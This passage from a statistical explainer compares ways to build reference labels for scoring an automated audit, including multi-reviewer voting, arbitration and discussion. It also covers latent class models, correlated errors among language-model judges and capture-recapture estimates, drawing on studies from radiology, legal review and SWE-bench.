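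- *Discussion to consensus.* The reviewers compare their verdicts and talk until they agree.
- *Senior arbiter.* Two reviewers work separately, and a more senior expert decides the items on which they differ.

These rules don't account for differences in skill between reviewers, apart from the arbiter's rank. Some statistical models instead give more weight to reviewers who appear more accurate.

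### The arithmetic of three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each have a recall of 70% and a specificity of 98%, like the reviewer in the running example, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three miss a given error with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the any-one rule finds 97.3% of the errors. A correct record stays unflagged only if all three pass it, so specificity falls to 0.98³, or 94.1%.

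Under majority vote, at least two of the three must find the error, which gives a recall of

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

A false alarm now requires two reviewers to flag the same correct record. This happens for 0.12% of correct records, so specificity is 99.9%.

The table applies both rules to the 1,000 records with 100 errors and scores the same audit against the resulting labels.

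| Reference | Errors found | False alarms | Audit's measured precision | Audit's measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70 | 18 | 46% | 65% |
| Any one of three | 97 | 53 | 64% | 54% |
| Majority of three | 78 | 1 | 50% | 79% |
| True values | 100 | 0 | 64% | 80% |

Neither rule corrects both measured precision and measured recall. The any-one rule confirms nearly all of the audit's correct flags, which restores measured precision, but most of the rule's 53 false alarms are counted as errors that the audit missed. Majority vote removes almost all the false alarms, which restores measured recall, but it still rejects about a fifth of the audit's correct flags.

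An evaluator with three separate verdicts on each record can measure precision with the any-one rule and recall with majority vote. This works less well when errors are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the any-one rule gives a measured precision of 19% instead of the true 14%. Majority vote gives a measured recall of 70%, which is still far better than the 25% from a single reviewer.

A third reviewer who reads only the disputed records produces the same labels as a majority vote, as long as they are no more accurate than the other two. When the first two agree, they already form a majority. In the example they differ on about 77 records, so the evaluator needs about 2,077 reviews instead of 3,000. An arbiter who never made a mistake would raise recall from 78% to 91%. Recall can't go higher because the first two reviewers miss the same 9% of the errors, and the arbiter never sees those records.

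The effect of discussion depends on how the reviewers behave. If one reviewer can point to an error and the others recognize it, the consensus can approach the 97% recall of the any-one rule without most of its false alarms. If two reviewers always defer to the third, the consensus is the third person's review, with a recall of 70%, which is worse than a vote among the same three people.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

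Reviewers who had the same training or consult the same sources will make some of the same mistakes. Suppose none of the three reviewers learned to look for 20 of the 100 errors, and each finds 87.5% of the other 80. Each reviewer still finds 70 errors, but the any-one rule's recall drops from 97% to 80%, while majority vote's recall drops by less than two percentage points.

Shared false alarms mainly hurt majority vote. If an outdated rule leads all three reviewers to flag the same 9 correct records, and each reviewer independently flags 9 other correct records, majority vote produces about 9 false alarms, instead of the 1 expected if all the false alarms were independent.

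Reviewers on a panel can also share a professional bias. *Peer review of the quality of care* found that ratings of medical care depended partly on whether the reviewer was a physician or a nurse practitioner.

#### Grading eye disease

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of combining reviewers' judgments of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 retinal photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately. The table shows how well each detected moderate or worse disease, with the specialists' consensus as the reference.

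| Grades | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 75% to 76% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Individual retina specialists | 74% to 82% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |

The specialists' own scores are probably too high, because their first grades contributed to the consensus. The ophthalmologists had no part in the consensus, so their results are a better test of what voting achieves.

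Voting raised the ophthalmologists' recall about as much as expected if their mistakes were unrelated, but it did little to improve specificity. If their false alarms had been unrelated, the majority would have wrongly flagged one or two of the roughly 1,600 photographs without moderate disease, but it flagged 31. Dust and lens artifacts, which can look like small lesions, probably account for some of these. Across all grades, the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus over an artifact on 39 photographs, and it chose the more severe grade on 33 of them. The ophthalmologists may also have wrongly flagged some of the 31 because they shared a looser standard for moderate disease.

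Of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease in the final reference, the discussion added 25 that the specialists' majority vote had missed. Krause and colleagues had no better type of scan to check whether these additions were right.

The choice of reference also changed which improvements to a grading program seemed important. The researchers measured three versions of the program by AUC, the chance that it scores a diseased photograph higher than a healthy one.

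| Program | AUC against majority vote | AUC against consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| With higher image resolution | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| With all improvements | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The order is the same under both references, but higher resolution accounts for about three quarters of the gain under majority vote and only about two fifths under consensus. The researchers had tuned their programs on other photographs with consensus grades, which may have favored the final version in the consensus column.

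#### Three developers per task

OpenAI used a form of the any-one rule in 2024 to clean up SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any one of them saw a serious problem with its description or with the tests used to check whether a fix works. This removed about 68% of the tasks. OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

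In early 2026, OpenAI re-audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models had not solved them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59%, or about 82 tasks. So about 16% of the benchmark has serious problems even if the other 362 tasks have none.

Three independent developers who each recognized 70% of the flawed tasks would have let through only 2.7% of them. Even if all 1,699 tasks had been flawed, 46 would have been let through, fewer than the 82 that were. Unless the later engineers applied a much stricter standard, the developers either recognized far less than 70% of the flawed tasks or missed the same ones. Shared misses seem likely, because a test that rejects a correct fix is equally hard for all three developers to notice until someone writes that fix.

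### Choosing a rule to fit the error

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) asked whether a different panel would have produced the same labels. They divided nine radiologists into two groups. Six radiologists, three from each group, read each of 1,100 chest X-rays, and neither panel of three saw the other's work. The readers in each panel then discussed their disagreements in anonymous written comments, for up to two rounds in the main comparison.

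The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, first between single readers from the two groups and then between the two panels under each rule.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any one flags | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Hazy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
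| Fluid in the lung | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority vote improved agreement for every finding, but the best rule varied by finding. Radiologists disagreed about fractures mostly because some had overlooked one. They almost always accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so discussion worked well, as did counting a fracture as present if any one radiologist reported it.

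The radiologists usually saw the same hazy patch but disagreed about what to call it. Under the any-one rule, the label then depends on the panel member who uses the term most freely. The two panels agreed no better on these hazy areas than two single readers did. Discussion improved agreement most for fluid in the lung, where the radiologists disagreed about how much counts as abnormal. It slightly reduced agreement on nodules, because one panel became more inclined to answer "possibly", which the analysis counted as "present".

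The same distinction applies to automated audits. A wrong sum or a left-right mix-up is like a fracture, because anyone can confirm it once someone has found it. For such errors, the any-one rule works well if each flag is then checked. Judging whether an omission is serious enough to count is more like judging fluid in the lung, so reviewers need a written threshold before they vote or talk.

The two panels still disagreed after discussion. On one image, they reached opposite conclusions about whether there was air around the lung. For every finding except fractures, the second panel still reported between 25 and 66 more cases than the first. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check which panel was right.

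### What a senior arbiter settles

When the US Department of Justice examined Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI, 225 attorneys sorted 1.6 million documents by whether they were relevant to the government's request. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two teams of five experienced reviewers repeat the work on a random sample of 5,000 documents, without knowing the original decisions. The teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents, with a kappa of only 0.24. A senior Verizon lawyer, also an author of the paper, decided the other 1,487.

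The number of relevant documents depends heavily on the rule.

| Who decides | Documents labeled relevant |
|---|---|
| Original attorneys | 488 (10%) |
| Both new teams must agree | 580 (12%) |
| Senior lawyer decides the disputes | 955 (19%) |
| Either new team is enough | 2,067 (41%) |

The lawyer sided with one team on 796 documents and with the other on 691, so by this standard neither team was much better. The adjudicated labels matched the original review on 79.8% of the documents, compared with 75.6% and 72.0% for the two teams. But much of this gain came from the lawyer labeling fewer documents relevant, as the original attorneys had. Kappa, calculated from the paper's counts, rose only from about 0.15 to 0.20. Of the 488 documents the original attorneys had found relevant, the adjudicated labels marked 216 as relevant, fewer than the two teams' 238 and 263.

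A senior lawyer has special authority to decide what counts as relevant, because lawyers make that decision partly on strategy, such as how much risk of a legal challenge their client will accept. That authority doesn't make the lawyer better at noticing a sentence on page 40. If the teams disagreed because one overlooked something, the lawyer might overlook it too. The lawyer also didn't see the 3,513 documents on which the teams agreed.

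The labels also depend on who can appeal to the arbiter. Roitblat and colleagues describe a 2008 competition in which teams testing legal search systems could appeal the reviewers' labels to a senior authority. The teams appealed 966 of 13,339 labels, and the authority upheld about 80% of the appeals. On one topic, the appeals raised the leading team's measured recall by 47%, to 0.62. Many of those corrections may have been right, but a team has little reason to appeal a wrong label that helps its score. This creates a one-sided pressure similar to that in discrepant analysis.

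### Agreement after discussion

Reviewers who discuss a case until they agree may still be wrong. An experiment with 13 physicians measured how much of the agreement gained through discussion would extend to other reviewers. The physicians rated the care of 95 hospital patients with dangerous laboratory results, such as signs of kidney failure or very low potassium. They first worked alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the cases again.

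| Rating | Comparison | Reliability before discussion | Reliability after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem | Within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the problem | Between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | Within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care | Between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion brought the partners' ratings much closer to each other but hardly any closer to those of physicians in other pairs. By the reliability formula given earlier, averaging the ratings of two physicians who had never spoken to each other would raise the reliability for quality of care from 0.14 to about 0.25, a larger gain than discussion produced. Even before they discussed a case, partners agreed with each other more than with outsiders, probably because they had picked up each other's habits on earlier cases.

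This result fits the X-ray study, in which discussion did improve agreement between panels on fractures. A radiologist can point to a broken rib, but a physician who thinks a colleague's patient received mediocre care can often only argue the point.

A written argument from a model can produce agreement in the same way. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists independently graded 1,200 language model answers to patients' questions, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the same answers. The radiologists and a senior colleague read the model's scores and reasons before settling the final grades. On 65 disputed answers, the radiologists' agreement rose from 0.13 to 0.85 on a chance-corrected scale, and the panel adopted the model's reasoning in about 90% of the conflicts.

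Shin and colleagues suggest that a model could serve as a "Consensus Harmonizer". The model's reasons may well have exposed real omissions, but four people who had read the same wrong explanation could have agreed just as closely. Giving the 65 answers to a new panel that had not seen the model's reasons would help to show which happened.

#### Rank and persuasion

A confident or senior reviewer can decide the outcome of a discussion without having the better evidence. *Doctor's Orders* (Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI product on chest X-rays of 477 patients. Two radiologists, one with over 5 years of experience and the other with over 20, gave identical readings for 274 patients and re-read the other 203 together. Of the 226 abnormal findings in the final reference, 119 came from the joint reading. If the less experienced radiologist usually deferred to the other,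 more than half of the abnormal findings are essentially one person's opinion. The consensus labels alone can't show whether this happened.

Duggan and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the panel members' names and changing the order in which they commented. Members could still persuade each other with evidence. In one case, two of the three radiologists had called a heart normal, and the third changed their minds by measuring its width relative to the chest.

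#### Recording the verdicts first

If each reviewer records a verdict before any discussion, the evaluator can calculate the original agreement, try different voting rules and see who changed their mind. In *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, Sun, Jiang and Chen (2026) had two medical trainees independently review 270 AI-written X-ray reports. The trainees then settled 207 disagreements by discussion, without knowing which version of the system had written each report, and a third reviewer decided another 38. The paper reports agreement before discussion of 78% for major omissions (kappa 0.54) and 81% for major unsupported findings (kappa 0.58). These figures show that the labels rest on many judgment calls, which the final consensus alone would have hidden.

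Some evaluators report the range of reviewers' verdicts instead of having the reviewers discuss their disagreements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 cancer-care decisions and found 845 that no model got right. Wrong official answers could have explained this, so two oncologists re-examined the answers to 80 of the 845 without seeing each other's verdicts or any model's output. Both called the official answer wrong on 2 items (2.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.7% to 8.7%), and at least one did so on 3 (3.8%, 1.3% to 10.5%).

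The two rules give nearly the same result, so the choice between them matters much less here than the makeup of the sample. About a third of the 845 items came from published case reports of colorectal cancer, for which the official answer was the treatment the patient had received. Only 3 of the 80 sampled items were case-report items, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the official answers to these were much less reliable. The low error rate is therefore good evidence that the official answers are reliable for items based on treatment guidelines, but weak evidence for items from case reports. The oncologists also saw the official answers, so anchoring may have lowered the error rate they found.

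### Three reviews of a few items or one review of many

An evaluator who can pay for 3,000 reviews can cover 3,000 records once or 1,000 records three times. In the running example, the results would be as follows, with approximate 95% margins for sampling error.

| Design | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 records, one review each | 46% ± 5 | 65% ± 6 |
| 1,000 records, three reviews each | 64% ± 8 (any one flags) | 79% ± 9 (majority vote) |
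| True values | 64% | 80% |

To measure how good an audit is, it is better to have three reviewers check each of fewer records than to have one reviewer check each of more records, provided that the reviewers' mistakes are mostly unrelated. Single reviews give narrower margins of error, but around the wrong values. If the reviewers share most of their mistakes, the extra reviews add little, and a reviewer with different training or sources would help more than a third colleague from the same department.

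Single reviews can be better for determining which of two audits is more precise. Suppose another audit flags as many records but has a true precision of 50%. With one review per record, the measured gap is about 10 points and the margin of error is 7. With three reviews and the any-one rule, the gap is about 13 points, but the margin of error is 12. The larger, single-review sample separates the audits more clearly, even though both of its precision figures are too low. This assumes that the reviewer treats both audits' flags alike.

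Sending only the disputed records to a third reviewer lets the same number of reviews cover more records. In the running example, 3,000 reviews would cover about 1,440 records and give the same labels as a three-person vote. The saving is smaller when reviewers often disagree. The two legal teams differed on 30% of their documents, so a third opinion on each dispute would have brought the total to about 11,500 reviews, compared with 15,000 if three reviewers had read every document. At the original review's cost of $8.50 per document, this would have saved about $30,000.

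An evaluator can also have most items reviewed once and send a random subset to a panel. If the panel is accurate enough, the evaluator can use its labels to estimate how often the single reviewer misses errors and raises false alarms, then correct the scores on the rest. Krause and colleagues divided their effort in a similar way in building their grading program. They reserved the specialists' consensus for 3,737 photographs (0.22% of the development set), which they used to choose between versions of the program, and trained it on less laborious grades for the other 1.67 million.

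## Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

Even a good panel gets some reference labels wrong. An alternative is to treat every verdict as fallible, including the senior expert's, and estimate each party's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Statisticians have done this with medical tests for decades, but it requires more information than one audit and one reviewer provide.

### Three numbers and five unknowns

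In the running example, the audit and the reviewer both flag 57 of the 1,000 records. The audit alone flags 68, the reviewer alone flags 31, and neither flags the other 844. Because the four counts must add up to 1,000, only three of them are independent. The evaluator wants five figures: the prevalence of errors, plus recall and specificity for both the audit and the reviewer. With more unknowns than independent counts, very different sets of figures fit the same data.

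| Explanation | Prevalence | Audit's recall | Audit's specificity | Reviewer's recall | Reviewer's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is always right | 8.8% | 65% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| The audit is always right | 12.5% | 100% | 100% | 46% | 96.5% |
| Both make unrelated mistakes | 10% | 80% | 95% | 70% | 98% |

The counts fit every row equally well. A sample of a million records would estimate the same proportions more precisely, but it still wouldn't show which row is correct.

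Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, extend this count to any number of observers. With $R$ observers and yes-or-no verdicts, there are $2R + 1$ unknowns and $2^R - 1$ free numbers. Two observers give 5 unknowns and 3 numbers, three give 7 and 7, and four give 9 and 15. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, because this biases everyone else's estimated error rates. A gold-standard evaluation makes the same assumption about the reviewer by setting their recall and specificity to 100%, which leaves three unknowns in the two-observer case.

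### Correcting for known error rates

If the evaluator already knows how often the reviewer errs, that also leaves three unknowns. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) published correction formulas for this case, which assume that the two parties' mistakes are unrelated. Let $N$ be the number of records, $n_A$ and $n_R$ the numbers that the audit and the reviewer flag, $n_{AR}$ the number that both flag, and $f_R$ the reviewer's false-alarm rate. The audit's recall is then

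$$r_A = \frac{n_{AR} - f_R\,n_A}{n_R - f_R\,N}$$

In the running example, this is (57 − 2.5) / (88 − 20), or 80%, which is the true value. If all 1,000 records were correct, the reviewer would still flag about 20 of them, so real errors account for the other 68 of the reviewer's 88 flags. By the same reasoning, real errors account for 54.5 of the 57 flags the reviewer shares with the audit. The records flagged by the audit therefore contain 54.5/68, or 80%, of the errors. Similar formulas give the specificity and the prevalence.

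The estimated recall is sensitive to the reviewer's assumed false-alarm rate. Assuming a specificity of 97% instead of 98% raises the estimate to about 92%, and assuming 96% raises it to 108%, which is impossible.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested the correction on simulated data. The correction worked well when the mistakes were unrelated and the disease was neither very rare nor very common. At a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected recall was about five trillion, because the correction's denominator was almost zero in some samples.

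They also applied it to a study of 261 patients with HIV, which compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy. The cell test's measured recall was 65%. Using an earlier estimate that the biopsy had a recall of 74% and a specificity of 91%, they corrected this to 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 95%. The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the biopsy's error rates. If the biopsy's specificity were 89% instead of 91%, the formula would give the cell test a recall of almost 100%.

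The correction also fails when the audit and the reviewer make the same mistakes. In the earlier case halfway between unrelated mistakes and the greatest possible overlap, both flagged 72 records. Even with the reviewer's exact error rates, the formula gives a recall of about 102%. The evaluator can tell that something is wrong because recall can't exceed 100%, but a smaller overlap would give a plausible figure that was still too high.

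### Two groups with different prevalence

A second group of items can supply the missing information even when the reviewer's error rates are unknown. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough if the prevalence differs between two groups and each test has the same error rates in both. Each group supplies three independent proportions, which gives six in total, enough to estimate the four error rates and two prevalences. If the prevalences are equal, the second group doesn't help identify the error rates.

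Their example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

With the Mantoux test as the gold standard, the Tine test's recall would be 14 out of 18, or 78%, in the school district and 97% in the sanatorium. Hui and Walter's method fits both sets of results with a single recall of 97%, and estimates the prevalence at 2.7% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test has few positives in the school district, and a large share of them are false alarms. When the Tine test correctly gives a negative result for one of these, the comparison counts it as a miss.

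Hui and Walter checked their estimates against 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. They had estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among these patients, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This is reassuring, especially since both are skin tests, whereas Hui and Walter consider unrelated mistakes a reasonable assumption for tests that work differently, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The check doesn't cover shared false alarms, because all 362 patients had the disease.

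For an automated audit, the two groups could be reports from two departments with similar kinds of errors but different error rates. First drafts and reports that a colleague has already corrected would be a poor choice, because the colleague has probably removed the obvious errors, and both the audit and the reviewer would find a smaller share of the rest. Walter and Irwig describe a similar worry about a test for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Where the disease is more common, people may carry heavier infections, which are easier to detect.

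### Three or more reviewers

With three parties, the data give as many independent frequencies as there are unknowns, so one group of items is enough. The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which applied it to five anesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. The method alternates between estimating how likely each item is to be wrong and how accurate each party is, using each set of estimates to improve the other.

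Suppose a second reviewer with a recall of 60% and a specificity of 95% also checks the 1,000 records, and all mistakes are unrelated. For each combination of flags, the table shows the number of records and the algorithm's estimate of how likely those records are to be wrong.

| Who flags the record | Records | Starting label | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | Error | Over 99% | Over 99% |
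| Audit and reviewer 1 | 23 | Error | 93% | 96% |
| Audit and reviewer 2 | 17 | Error | 82% | 87% |
| Both reviewers | 9 | Error | 84% | 90% |
| Only the audit | 51 | No error | 8% | 19% |
| Only reviewer 1 | 22 | No error | 9% | 24% |
| Only reviewer 2 | 45 | No error | 3% | 8% |
| Nobody | 799 | No error | 0.1% | 0.3% |

1. *Start with a guess.* Majority vote labels 83 records as errors, so the first estimate of prevalence is 8.3%.
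2. *Estimate each party's accuracy.* The audit flagged 74 of the 83, a recall of 89%, and 51 of the other 917, a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The same calculation gives reviewer 1 a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, and reviewer 2 a recall of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 4.9%.
3. *Work out how likely each record is to be wrong.* Take a record that the audit and reviewer 2 flagged and reviewer 1 passed. If it is wrong, this combination has a probability of 0.892 × 0.205 × 0.723 = 0.132. If it is correct, the probability is 0.056 × 0.976 × 0.049 = 0.0027. Bayes' rule weights these by the prevalence:

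$$\frac{0.083 \times 0.132}{0.083 \times 0.132 + 0.917 \times 0.0027} \approx 0.82$$

4. *Estimate accuracy again, using fractions.* Each of those 17 records now counts as 0.82 of an error and 0.18 of a correct record. The fractions add up to about 85 errors, of which the audit flagged 73.5, so its estimated recall falls to 87%.
5. *Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.*

The final estimates are a prevalence of 10.0% and recalls of 81%, 70% and 61%, all within about a percentage point of the true values. Majority vote overstated every party's recall because each party's own vote helped decide what counted as an error. Here the algorithm gives the same labels as majority vote, since it doesn't move any combination of votes across the 50% line, but it estimates recall more accurately.

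Walter and Irwig used the same model on chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three radiologists had read for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The radiologists' estimated recalls were 76%, 64% and 75%, compared with 86%, 75% and 84% when each was measured against the majority. The model's recall estimates had standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points because the estimated prevalence was only about 5%.

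Which label is which also can't be determined from the verdicts alone, because swapping "error" and "no error" throughout, along with the error rates, fits the data equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to language models that grade other models' output, chooses the labeling that agrees better with majority vote.

The algorithm can be extended to cases where not every reviewer reads every item, and the manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes this extension as fairly simple. Some researchers run the algorithm with only two reviewers, but then they need outside information. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the verdicts of two language models, using 400 human labels to set the starting values and assuming that both models are usually right.

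### When agreement passes for accuracy

These estimates depend on conditional independence, the assumption that three parties agree beyond chance only because each is responding to the truth. If two of them agree because they learned the same outdated rule, the model treats that agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, made this visible by deriving a direct formula for the three-party case. Let $g_1$ be the share of items that the first party flags, and let $x_{12}$ be the amount by which the share flagged by both party 1 and party 2 exceeds what chance would produce. With an estimated prevalence $p$, the first party's estimated recall is

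$$r_1 = g_1 + \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\,\sqrt{\frac{x_{12}\,x_{13}}{x_{23}}}$$

A party whose flags are unrelated to the truth would have a recall of $g_1$, the share of records it flags. Any estimated recall above $g_1$ comes from the party's agreement with the others. In the example, the audit flags 12.5% of the records, and its agreement with the reviewers adds 68 percentage points to its estimated recall.

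Because $x_{23}$ is in the denominator, agreement between the two reviewers counts against the audit. Suppose seven of the false alarms that each reviewer raised alone fall on the same seven records, because both reviewers found the same outdated page. Nobody's true error rate has changed, but the audit's estimated recall drops from 81% to 68%, and reviewer 1's estimated false-alarm rate drops from 2% to 0.5%. Walter and Irwig saw the same danger in their X-ray data, in which the second radiologist appeared to be the least accurate. That radiologist may have been less skilled, or the other two may have made the same mistakes.

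Pepe and Janes tested the model on data from 666 people who had taken three hearing tests. A gold-standard measurement was also available, so they could check the estimates against it.

| | Model's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Recall of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| False-alarm rates of the three tests | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |
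| Share impaired among people positive on all three | 99% | 63% |

The model overestimated the accuracy of three mediocre tests. The results could not have revealed the error, because with only three tests the model has seven unknowns to fit seven numbers, and it can fit them whether or not the tests are conditionally independent. The abstract of the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

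Adding a fourth party leaves six degrees of freedom for checking the model's fit, but Walter and Irwig caution that such a test may miss real dependence between the parties' errors. Evaluators can also model shared mistakes, though they then have to choose what form the dependence takes. Pepe and Janes cite work by Albert and Dodd, who fitted several such models to the same data and got widely varying estimates of accuracy. Pepe and Janes advise strongly against using the method with three tests and are skeptical of it with more. Their advice seems right if the estimates are meant to replace a reference standard. Comparing the estimates with the scores from a single reviewer can still show how much the result depends on treating that reviewer as infallible.

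#### Language models as extra reviewers

An evaluator short of experts might use several language models as the additional reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference. The usual measure of how many independent votes $n$ correlated judges are worth is

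$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such question. Their majority was right 72% of the time instead of the 94% that independence would predict. Dawid and Skene's algorithm and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps. Some of these "errors" concern sentences on which people themselves were divided, but Kohli found that this explained only a small part of the gap on the main dataset.

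Better models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

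If an audit runs on a model similar to those on the panel, the panel will tend to confirm the audit's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which mistakes the judges share before relying on their agreement.

### Calibrating single reviews with a small panel

In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how often radiologists misread scans when the colleagues who check them also make mistakes. A panel of three reviewers read a few hundred scans each, and a statistical model used their agreement to estimate how much to trust a single reviewer. The many remaining scans then needed only one review each.

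Suppose the original radiologist reported a healthy ligament (grade 0) and the reviewer saw a moderate injury (grade 1). In the simulation, the model estimated a 60% chance that the reviewer was right, a 34% chance that the original radiologist was right, and a 6% chance that both were wrong and the injury was severe. The disagreement therefore counts as 0.66 of an error by the original radiologist instead of a whole one. When the two agree, the model still allows for a small chance that both are wrong.

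Äijö and colleagues simulated 100 radiologists, each with a true error rate of 17%. The reviewers' error rates were 13%, 17% and 22%. Most methods used 9,000 reviews in total. Single review covered 90 scans per radiologist, and a three-person majority covered 30. The new method, BIRAR, used 900 reviews to review 300 scans three times each, and the other 8,100 for 81 single reviews per radiologist. A larger version of the majority method covered 90 scans per radiologist and took 27,000 reviews.

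The table shows the median difference between the measured and true error rates, in percentage points. The last two columns show the results when the simulation is repeated with all reviewers at the lowest or the highest of the three error rates.

| Method | Difference (95% interval) | Reviewers who err 13% of the time | Reviewers who err 22% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single review, treated as correct | +9.4 (0.7 to 18.8) | +9.4 | +15.1 |
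| Majority of three | +2.9 (−10.6 to 20.1) | +1.8 | +5.1 |
| Majority of three, with 27,000 reviews | +3.2 (−5.0 to 12.0) | +2.0 | +5.2 |
| BIRAR | −0.6 (−5.6 to 4.8) | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Perfect reviewer | 0.0 (−6.9 to 8.1) | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Treating one reviewer as correct made a typical radiologist's error rate appear to be about 26% instead of 17%. Tripling the number of reviews narrowed the majority method's interval but didn't remove its bias, because a majority of three is sometimes wrong. BIRAR was almost unbiased with more than 100 triple-reviewed scans. Gross errors, in which a radiologist confuses grade 0 with grade 2, had a true rate of 3%. Single review overstated this rate by 2.3 percentage points, while BIRAR was off by less than 0.1.

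However, the simulation favors the method because both the simulated data and the fitted model treat the radiologists' readings as independent given the true grade, according to the supplement. The results show that the method works when this main assumption holds, but they don't show what happens when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the researchers worked for Covera Health, a company that measures radiology quality.

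BIRAR also benefited from all 100 radiologists being equally good. It applies the same probabilities to everyone, which pulls each radiologist's estimate toward the group average. In a simplified case with two grades, where both the group and the reviewers are wrong 17% of the time, a disagreement counts as half an error and an agreement as about 4% of one. A radiologist who was wrong 30% of the time would get an estimated error rate of only about 21%. This pull toward the average probably explains why BIRAR's interval was narrower than the perfect reviewer's. The pull is also a serious drawback for finding unusually poor performers, which Äijö and colleagues suggest as a use for such measures. Evaluators who adapt the method to automated audits should estimate the probabilities separately for each audit, or the differences between audits will look too small.

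### Estimating the errors that nobody found

*Capture–recapture* can estimate how many errors remain after two people have searched for them. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The mathematician George Pólya applied the same reasoning to proofreading in the 1970s, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Demographers were already using the formula to estimate numbers of births and deaths, according to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*.

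Suppose reviewer A finds 60 confirmed errors and reviewer B finds 50, with 40 in common. A found 40 of B's 50 errors, or 80%. If B's errors are typical of all the errors, A also found about 80% of the total, which must then be 60 / 0.8 = 75. In general, if the reviewers find $a$ and $b$ errors with $c$ in common, then

$$\text{total} \approx \frac{ab}{c} \qquad \text{missed by both} \approx \frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}$$

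The two reviewers found 70 different errors between them. By the second formula, from Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes*, about 20 × 10 / 40 = 5 errors remain. Chance alone makes any number from 0 to about 11 plausible.

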